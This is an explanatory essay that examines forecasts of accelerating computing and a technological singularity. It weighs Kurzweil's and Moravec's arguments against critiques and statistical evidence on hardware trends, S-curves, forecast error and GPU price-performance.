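# Whether exponential trends in computing and software will persist: forecasts and critiques

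## The argument from exponential growth, premise by premise

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Computing is its best-known example in technology. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that the computing a given sum of money buys rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and another millionfold by 1980. Since the 1960s, a number of engineers, mathematicians and futurists have argued that if computers keep improving at such a pace, machines will match human thought, and that the trend can be used to estimate roughly when. Many of them call what comes next the singularity, a period of change too fast for anyone to foresee its results.

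Proponents seldom lay this reasoning out in steps. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, comes closest to giving all of it in one text, and from his essay and its predecessors one can reconstruct seven premises:

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper.
2. People spend more and more on it.
3. Software improves as well, so the same hardware does more.
4. What machines can do rises with these inputs.
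5. Enough computing, with good enough software, reproduces human cognition.
6. Machines at that level speed up the research that produced them.
7. The gains reach people broadly.

Kurzweil defends all of these premises, though not equally well. His evidence on hardware covers 49 machines across a century. His evidence on software price-performance comes from one product category, speech recognition, where a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985 and one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2000. He is more careful about the step from hardware to mind than his critics sometimes acknowledge, calling brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

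One can reject one premise of the argument and still accept others. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already good enough for human-level AI and that the field was missing theoretical breakthroughs (he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins). McCarthy could hold this view without disputing that computing was getting cheaper. If he was right, trends in computing costs could not have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. One can also doubt that chips will keep improving and still expect rapid progress, as long as spending and software make up the difference.

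### Where the argument came from

The main parts of the argument come from two 1965 papers. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) reported that the number of components per chip at which each component costs least had roughly doubled every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He did not discuss thinking machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design still better ones. His central argument does not depend on a trend, and he thought designers would have to understand more about the brain, thought, or both before they could build such a machine.

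Moravec joined the two lines of thought in the 1970s. By his own account, he estimated the brain's computing needs, charted the falling cost of transistors in 1974, and concluded that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough hardware in about ten years. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of one million. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) moved almost directly from the steady hardware curve to a forecast of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If the forecast failed, he expected hardware curves to flatten in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, built a similar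 case from estimates of the brain's processing power, a hardware forecast and a survey of ways to create the software. Kurzweil then generalised the argument in a 1999 book, the 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

### Kinds of growth

Growth is exponential if its doubling time stays the same, however long that is, though people often misuse the word to mean just "fast". In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account. At 1% interest a year, the balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

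The behaviour of the doubling time is a convenient way to tell all the relevant curves apart. Below, $x$ is the quantity, $x_0$ is its starting value, $t$ is the time elapsed and $T$ is a doubling time. The other letters are positive constants, with $c$ greater than 1.

| Growth | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x = x_0 + at$ | Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
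| Power-law | $x = at^p$ | Lengthens in proportion to the time elapsed |
| Exponential | $x = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ | Constant |
| Logistic (S-curve) | $x = \dfrac{K}{1 + (K/x_0 - 1)\,2^{-t/T}}$ | Close to $T$ at first, then longer; above half the ceiling $K$ there are no more doublings |
| Double exponential | $x = x_0 \cdot 2^{a(c^t - 1)}$ | Shrinks, but never reaches zero |
| Hyperbolic | $x = \dfrac{x_0}{1 - t/t^*}$ | Shrinks to zero at the date $t^*$ |

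On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, a logistic curve flattens towards its ceiling, and faster growth curves upward. A power law looks straight only when both axes are logarithmic. This is easy to miss because power laws often relate one quantity to another, such as error to computing used, rather than to time.

An exponential also has no "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term for the point after which growth explodes. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on the Princeton CITP post, observes that an exponential looks the same from every point on it. If something doubles yearly, any ten-year stretch of its curve is a copy of the previous ten years multiplied by 1,024. Where the curve appears to bend on an ordinary chart depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

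Both Moravec and Kurzweil believed that computing had grown faster than exponentially. Moravec's chart of machines from 1900 to 1997 curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, and he estimated that the doubling time fell from two years in the period after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Kurzweil's estimates were three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966, and one year by 2001. He fitted the trend with a double exponential derived from a small model in which computing power and spending both add to the stock of design knowledge.

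A double exponential is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil says that his singularity involves no mathematical infinity. Reaching infinity by a finite date requires something like the hyperbolic curve. If the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The usual reason for expecting such growth is that faster machines would design their successors faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Felten sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time.

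That last claim is too strong. In a comment on the same post, Paul Christiano replies that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. This is faster than exponential growth over the long run, even though output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. He agrees that growth rates can't rise forever. To him, the important question is whether they can reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting limits, since most people would call that a singularity whether or not it is one mathematically.

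### Converting doubling times

Forecasters quote some trends as doubling times and others as yearly factors. If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, its yearly factor is

$$g = 2^{12/T}$$

and in the other direction $T = 12 \ln 2 / \ln g$. A doubling time of seven months gives $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3 times a year. (Dividing 12 by 7 gives 1.7, which is the number of doublings in a year and not the factor.) Moravec's 1974 chart had transistor costs falling a hundredfold per decade, which works out at a halving every 18 months.

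People use "Moore's law" for different doubling times, and even small differences compound, so two people extrapolating it can end up thirtyfold apart after a decade without either making an arithmetical mistake. Moore's 1965 paper has components per chip doubling every year. Kurzweil cites Moore's figure from the mid-1970s, a doubling of transistors every 24 months, which is what the term usually means today. Felten uses the name for a rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every 12, 18 and 24 months gives growth by factors of about 1,000, 100 and 32.

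### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Kenny's more important point for the argument as a whole is that many natural processes that look exponential turn out to be logistic, and that it is nearly impossible to predict the turn from the curve until one has almost reached it. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and double every year, while another starts at 1 with the same initial doubling time but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

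| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | under 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

An exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every year looks much like the early part of a logistic curve with the same starting point and growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the two differ by 3%, which is less than the measurement error in most data on technology. After ten years the logistic curve is at about half the exponential's value, and by year 15 it has almost stopped growing. If the ceiling is 1,000,000 instead, the curves differ by only 0.1% in year ten, and the gap reaches half in about year 20. A good exponential fit over the first decade is therefore compatible with no ceiling, or with any ceiling far enough above the last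 data point.

The difficulty of predicting when growth will slow is a problem for confident critics as much as for confident forecasters. Someone who says "every exponential is really an S-curve" may well be right and still have no idea whether the curve will bend next year or in forty years. Estimating when it will bend requires evidence about the ceiling from a source other than the trend.

Moore based his forecast on more than the trend, which he drew through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of Moore's law. He also calculated that 65,000 components, at the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, on wafers usually an inch or more across. He then considered yields and heat and found no fundamental obstacle. He called the rate of increase "a bit more uncertain" over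 the longer term and vouched for about ten years of growth.

### Quantities that are easy to confuse

The other common error is to establish a trend in one quantity and then claim it for another. *Transistors per chip* is the narrowest of the quantities used in these arguments, and even in Moore's paper it does not change at the same rate as cost. He expected the number of components in the cheapest design to rise twentyfold in five years, from 50 to about 1,000, while the manufacturing cost of each component fell tenfold.

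*Price-performance* is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil prefers it to transistor counts because it also reflects improvements in computer design. The two measures can grow at quite different rates. By his account, the number of transistors doubled every 24 months and circuits also became twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in that time, or doubled every year.

*Spending* is separate again, and the computing available to a researcher is the product of spending and price-performance. Moravec recalls that the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) for some 35 years, until around 1990, although computing was getting cheaper all that time. In the 1970s, a computer that fast cost a million dollars; by the mid-1980s, a workstation for tens of thousands of dollars could match it. The field had used the improvement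 to cut costs rather than to get more computing. Price-performance grew steeply and exponentially over those decades, but a chart of the computing behind a typical AI experiment would have been flat.

In an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, IEET (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress in AI depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest machine available to any researcher. If the median sets the pace, Hanson pointed out, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing all the rest.

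The usual measure for present-day AI is *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train one model. *Effective compute* multiplies this by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Its yearly growth factor is the product of the growth factors for spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. In an invented example where price-performance doubles every two years, and spending and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, effective compute grows about 5.7-fold a year (√2 × 2 × 2). If budgets stop growing, that falls to about 2.8-fold, even though chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The combined trend is smooth until then and doesn't show how much of the growth came from spending.

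*Capability*, meaning what a system can do, is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Moravec's evidence that capability follows hardware is a series of computer vision tasks. At 1 MIPS, a program can track a white line; at 10, it can follow complex grey-scale patches; at 100, it can follow roads; at 1,000, it has a coarse sense of three-dimensional space; and at 10,000, it can find objects in clutter. Capability does depend on hardware here, but each step requires ten times as much computing power as the last, so a computer that doubles in speed every year advances one step about every 3.3 years. Whether to call that exponential or linear progress depends on how much one thinks each step is worth, which the hardware data do not measure.

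*Economic value* is even further removed from the computing trend. Kurzweil reports that his speech recognition company could sell the previous version of its software for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and could not give away the version before that, although the old programs worked as well as ever. The economy-wide figures he cites in support of his case show the same gap. While computing per dollar was doubling roughly every year, American labour productivity growth rose from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4% a year afterwards, with 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He argues that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so overstate inflation by at least one percentage point a year. Adding that point back gives productivity growth of about 3.4% a year, compared with 100% for computing per dollar.

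## What could justify extending a trend

After ten doublings, a forecaster needs a further reason to expect an eleventh, either a mechanism that will keep producing the growth or a record showing that trends of the same kind usually continue. Kurzweil offers a mechanism. The record comes mostly from J. Doyne Farmer of the University of Oxford and his collaborators, who tested extrapolation on dozens of technologies, most of them unrelated to computers.

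### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil puts the law of accelerating returns into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let $V$ be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and $W$ the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

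$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, whose solution is $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$. Knowledge and speed therefore both grow exponentially, with a doubling time of $\ln 2/(c_1 c_2)$.

The second equation stands for the idea that computers help to design their successors. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and writers, Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas workstations now work out many details of the next generation. This is a good reason to think that faster computers speed up the growth of knowledge. It's not a reason to think that they speed it up in exact proportion, and the exponential depends on that. Suppose knowledge grows as $V^a$ instead. Then, with the constants collected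 into $k$,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW^a, \qquad W = \left[W_0^{1-a} + (1-a)kt\right]^{1/(1-a)} \quad (a \neq 1)$$

If $a$ is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and $W$ eventually grows as a power of time, such as the square for $a = 0.5$ or the tenth power for $a = 0.9$. If $a$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at a finite date, when $W$ becomes infinite. $W$ grows exponentially only if $a = 1$. In the table, $W$ starts at 1, and its initial growth rate would double it every year if that rate held.

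| $a$ | $W$ after 10 years | $W$ after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,050,000 |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | Infinite after 14.4 years |

Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.9 makes $W$ about 175 times smaller after two decades. But each doubling takes only 7% longer than the one before, which would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data.

Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply a computer's speed instead of adding to it. Better chip wiring and a better algorithm, for example, each multiply the benefit of the other. He also writes out the case of $a$ above 1 but rejects it, because infinite knowledge seems implausible to him in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. He does not work through the case of $a$ below 1, which is the natural choice for anyone who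 thinks that each discovery makes the next one harder. He picks the equation largely for its fit to the trend, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the trend will continue.

To get the double exponential, he adds a further variable, the resources $N$ that people devote to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both speed and resources:

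$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V, \qquad W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4 t} - 1\right)\right]$$

The growth rate of $W$ rises exponentially because it is proportional to resources, $N$, which Kurzweil assumes grow exponentially. If resources levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

This matters a good deal for his later dates. His fit to twentieth-century machines gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

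$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\,-\,11.00}$$

The doubling time in this formula falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049. Kurzweil concludes from the formula that $1,000 will buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second around 2023 and $10^{26}$ around 2049. He estimates that these rates match one human brain and ten billion human brains, respectively. If the doubling time stayed at its 2000 value, the dates would be about 2026 and 2066. The acceleration therefore brings the first forecast forward by only about three years, but the second by about 17.

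### A succession of technologies

Kurzweil also makes a historical argument that doesn't depend on the equations. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he counts five technologies that carried computing through the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, transistors took over. He argues that the pressure to find a successor rises as the limits of the current technology become apparent. When he wrote this, he expected flat chips to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

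On this view, each technology can follow an S-curve while the whole series keeps growing exponentially. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about the computing demands of genetics, also describes the long trends in chips and data storage as many S-curves laid over one another. This is a fair answer to the objection that every technology has a ceiling. But the S-curves add up to an exponential only if each new technology raises the ceiling by about the same factor and arrives after about the same interval. If a new technology raises the ceiling a hundredfold every ten years, computing doubles every 18 months on average. If the interval stretches to 20 years, the doubling time becomes three years. So the forecaster still has to estimate when the next technology will arrive and how far it will raise the ceiling, and five technologies provide only four transitions to estimate from.

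Economic pressure also doesn't guarantee that a new technology will arrive to continue a trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three ways of generating electricity, all in industries with strong reasons to cut costs. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled.

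### Chips, systems and markets

To explain why computing improved so much faster than other technologies, one can look separately at the chip, the complete system and the market.

A chip contains huge numbers of nearly identical transistors, and its output depends on how many steps they perform per second. Shrinking each transistor by about 30% in length and width halves its area, so twice as many fit in the same space. A car has no comparable route to a fiftyfold improvement in fuel efficiency. For about 30 years, until the early 2000s, smaller transistors also allowed higher clock speeds without more heat per unit of area.

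At the level of the system, faster chips are of little use if memory, communication or cooling can't keep up, or if programs can't use many processors at once. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how serious this last problem is. If a fraction $p$ of a program has to run step by step, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)/n}$$

With $p = 0.1$, a hundred processors make the program only 9.2 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. But many tasks apply the same operations to a lot of data. Each processor can then take its own share of a larger problem, and a hundred processors do about 90 times as much work in the same time. This is how computer systems kept improving after clock speeds stalled.

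The market has to grow as well, because each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory. Rock's law, a rule of thumb that *The real cost of sequencing* also covers, has the cost of a chip factory doubling about every four years, or rising nearly sixfold in a decade. Chipmakers can pay for that only if sales expand. If every user persuades others at a constant rate $a$, the number of users $n$ follows $dn/dt = an$ and grows exponentially. In a population of $M$ people, however, the potential users run out:

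$$\frac{dn}{dt} = an\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)$$

This is the equation of a logistic curve. To keep growing, the industry has to move on to new products and new buyers before the old market fills up.

The three levels together make a better case for past growth than Kurzweil's two equations do, because each can be checked. The forecast they support is conditional, since a failure at any one level holds back the others. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a 2002 article in the journal *First Monday*, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi describes a case in which the market failed. In 1983, customers told chipmakers to expect about three times the demand that later appeared. The industry built the capacity, prices collapsed, and Intel laid off a third of its workforce. By Tuomi's account, the speed ratings of Intel's processors had already stopped rising in 1982 and did not rise again for about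 three and a half years.

Many writers explain Moore's law more simply, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Mollick's (2006) account of this view, companies turn the law's predictions into production goals, then appear to confirm the law by meeting them. He finds such praise for the law hard to reconcile with its actual performance. A shared target may well help thousands of suppliers coordinate, but only as long as engineers can meet it. This explanation also doesn't show why other industries can't get the same growth by announcing a target.

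### Whether the chip data are exponential

Tuomi's main, more radical claim is that Moore's law can't end because it "never was valid". Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as people often claim, the Pentium 4 would have had over a billion more. The pace also varied. Tuomi finds that the number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family was introduced, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

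Transistor counts then jumped, partly because Intel moved memory onto the processor. One Celeron processor from 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because it included memory. People fitting a trend can also choose how to date a chip. Tuomi notes that the 16-kilobit memory chip could be placed in 1976, when it became available, or around 1983, based on the volume shipped. He suspects that this kind of freedom helped make Moore's law popular.

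This is strong evidence against the 18-month version and against a steady pace, but weak evidence against long-run exponential growth. Going from 2,250 transistors to 42 million takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24 or 25 months. By Tuomi's own calculation, a two-year doubling time overshoots the Pentium 4 by only about 10 million transistors, an error of roughly a quarter after nearly 19,000-fold growth.

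Kurzweil can also reply that his law is about how much computing a dollar buys, not transistor counts, so the price data Tuomi collects are more relevant to it. Studies available around 1990 found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi converts this to a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for something that grows by 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% a year halves in 23, both still longer than 18 months.

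Later figures are more favourable to Kurzweil. In one series Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994, and 41% from 1994 to 1999. The halving time dropped from 42 months to 20 and then 16, which is the acceleration Kurzweil describes. However, Tuomi also cites an estimate that personal computer prices fell by only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000, halving every 45 months. The halving times in these late-1990s estimates differ nearly threefold, largely because economists disagree about how to value a better machine.

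The economist Arnold Kling concludes from Tuomi's article that the true doubling time of computing may be closer to three years, which he says matters greatly for long-range predictions such as Kurzweil's. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months produces a result about a thousand times larger than doubling every three years.

### S-curves and milestones

The physicist and futurist Theodore Modis accepts that growth has looked exponential so far, but he argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve. He calculates that the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. From there, he writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, growth can continue by only about one more order of magnitude.

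The figure of 13% marks roughly where one might notice a logistic curve falling below the exponential it began as. If the curve started far below its ceiling, it is 13% below that exponential when it reaches 13% of the ceiling, and it can still grow by a factor of $1/0.13$, or 7.7. But Kurzweil's knee depends only on the scale of the chart, not on a measured shortfall, and his data grow faster than a simple exponential. Modis has worked out how much growth remains once a curve visibly falls behind, but he needs separate evidence that the curve for computing has done so.

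Kurzweil and Modis also appeal to much longer trends, in the turning points of cosmic, biological and human history. Modis combined thirteen lists of such events, one of them his own, into a set of "canonical milestones", according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Kurzweil reads the shrinking gaps between milestones as acceleration that will continue, while Modis fits a logistic curve that peaked around 1990. Modis observed that if the trend were exponential, 2025 alone should have brought more milestones than the entire twentieth century. That year has passed, but nobody can check the prediction without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

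The lack of such a rule is a problem for both readings. Suppose someone picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, and on logarithmic axes they fall on a straight line that runs towards the present. This pattern appears even without any acceleration in history, whenever the compiler gives about equal attention to each tenfold step back in time. People tend to do this because they know and care more about recent events. A list made in the same way in 1600 would have converged on 1600. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis recalls that the BBC programme *Horizon* found even his own publications "too speculative".

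### How well extrapolation has worked

A less subjective test is to stand at some past date, forecast from the data available then, and compare the result with what happened. Statisticians call this hindcasting. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used it to compare six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 and in which cost $p$ falls as a power of cumulative production $x$, the total number of units ever made:

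$$p = p_1 x^{-w}$$

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production $x$ cuts the cost by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-w}$. In one test, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found it again only slightly ahead of Moore's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

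Wright's law becomes Moore's law when production grows exponentially, as it often does. If cumulative production is $x = x_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives a cost of $p = p_1 x_0^{-w} e^{-wgt}$, which falls exponentially with time. The two laws give different forecasts when production stops accelerating. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, cumulative production rises in a straight line, so costs fall ever more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law. Forecasting costs with Wright's law therefore requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies the law to rocket launches, and its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. The forecast also depends on the starting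 year chosen, because costs have fallen faster with experience since around 2010 than they did before.

Farmer and Lafond went further and asked how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They model the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, the logarithm of cost, $y$, changes each year by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. The more usual approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each deviation as temporary. Kurzweil similarly says in his appendix that the economy "snaps back" to its trend after a recession. In a random walk, there is no line to return to, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

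If one estimates $\mu$ from $m$ yearly changes and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term of the forecast error comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which throws the forecast off in proportion to how far ahead it reaches. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the second term is larger.

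Shocks also tend to resemble those of the previous year, which makes the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond capture this with a parameter $\theta$, and a value of 0.63 matches the errors in their data. If $A$ stands for the bracket in the previous formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance of the forecast is then

$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)A - 2\theta\right]$$

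Take the cost of a transistor. Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years, so $m = 37$, and they estimate $\mu = -0.50$ and $K = 0.24$. The central forecast is a fall of 39% a year, or a halving about every 17 months. For ten years ahead, the logarithm of cost should fall by 5, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.15. Two standard deviations on either side cover about 95% of outcomes:

| Years ahead | Lower edge of the fall | Central forecast | Upper edge of the fall |
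|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15-fold | 150-fold | 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 590-fold | 22,000-fold | 820,000-fold |

The same calculation gives a central estimate of about 14 years for transistors to become a thousand times cheaper than they were at the end of the data, with a band from about nine to 21 years. So even with nearly four decades of data on one of the steadiest-looking trends in technology, the date is uncertain by about 12 years.

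Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each made from only six years of data, and the errors grew with distance about as the model predicts. The data include several trends that broke, so the error bands allow for breaks of the size and frequency in that sample. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data at those horizons are thin. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the steepness of computing's trend is no reason to expect it to be easier to predict.

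There are two reasons not to apply this success directly to the larger argument. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement. They made this selection using the full data, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results therefore describe how well extrapolation works for technologies that did go on to improve, and probably overstate how well it works for a technology whose future is still unknown. Second, their tests stop at 20 years, while Kurzweil made his 2005 forecast for 2049, 44 years ahead.

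## Whether hardware will keep getting cheaper

Farmer and Lafond's method treats the cost of a transistor as a series of numbers and leaves out how engineers reduced it. That history helps in judging whether the trend can continue, because engineers changed their methods almost completely in the mid-2000s.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, not their speed. The 1965 version had that number doubling every year, and the 1975 version every two years. The gains in speed came from a second regularity, called Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described in 1974.

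A transistor is a switch. Each time it switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance $C$ at a voltage $V$, so at $f$ switches per second it uses power in proportion to

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor $k$ and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance then falls by $k$, and the transistor can switch $k$ times as fast. Its new power is

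$$P' \propto \frac{C}{k}\cdot\frac{V^2}{k^2}\cdot kf \propto \frac{P}{k^2}$$

Each transistor also takes up $1/k^2$ of its former area, so $k^2$ times as many fit on the chip, and the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With $k = 1.4$, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster on the same total power, so existing programs sped up without anyone rewriting them.

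Shrinking transistors without increasing the heat per unit of area depended on lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows by up to a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts that designers lower its switching threshold. By the mid-2000s they could hardly lower the voltage any further. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and clock speeds rise, the power per transistor no longer falls, and heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. Even if the clock speed stays fixed, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

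Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds, which had doubled every 2.2 years, from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000. Fast desktop processors now reach 5 or 6 gigahertz, compared with the about 7,000 gigahertz they would have reached by 2026 at that pace.

Engineers still got more transistors with each generation of chips, but they needed new ways to turn them into speed. They first put several processors, or cores, on one chip, which speeds up only programs that can use them. They also turned to specialised chips, above all the graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs at about a third of a general processor's clock speed but does around a hundred times as many calculations in parallel. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores to its GPUs. Each one multiplies two small matrices in a single step, and such multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation.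 Designers also cut numerical precision, since a 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs simpler circuits to multiply. Most recently they have used new packaging to join two large pieces of silicon, or dies, into one processor and place stacks of memory chips beside it.

### How fast chips improve now

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that 16-bit speed per chip grows 36% a year across chips from many makers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports 62% a year for 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 22-fold gain and the second about 125-fold.

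| Quantity | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip | Epoch AI, many makers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per chip | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit speed per chip | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Precision-adjusted speed per dollar, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 years |
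| Memory bandwidth per chip | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8% | 9 years |
| Price at release | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 15% | 5 years |
| Rated power | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 5% | 15 years |

Part of the gap between 36% and 62% comes from the choice of chips, since Epoch AI gives weight to many that few people use. The rest comes from how each group treats Tensor Cores and similar matrix circuits. Epoch AI fits them separately from a chip's ordinary circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single line that switches to the Tensor Cores once they appear, arguing that both kinds of circuit compete for the same silicon area. The single line fairly describes what buyers got, but it's a less reliable basis for a forecast because the switch happened only once and makes the whole line steeper.

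The two groups agree much more closely on performance per dollar. Epoch AI, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, estimates growth of 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI gets 45% and Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41%. But Epoch AI's data cover only three years, and its average largely reflects one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

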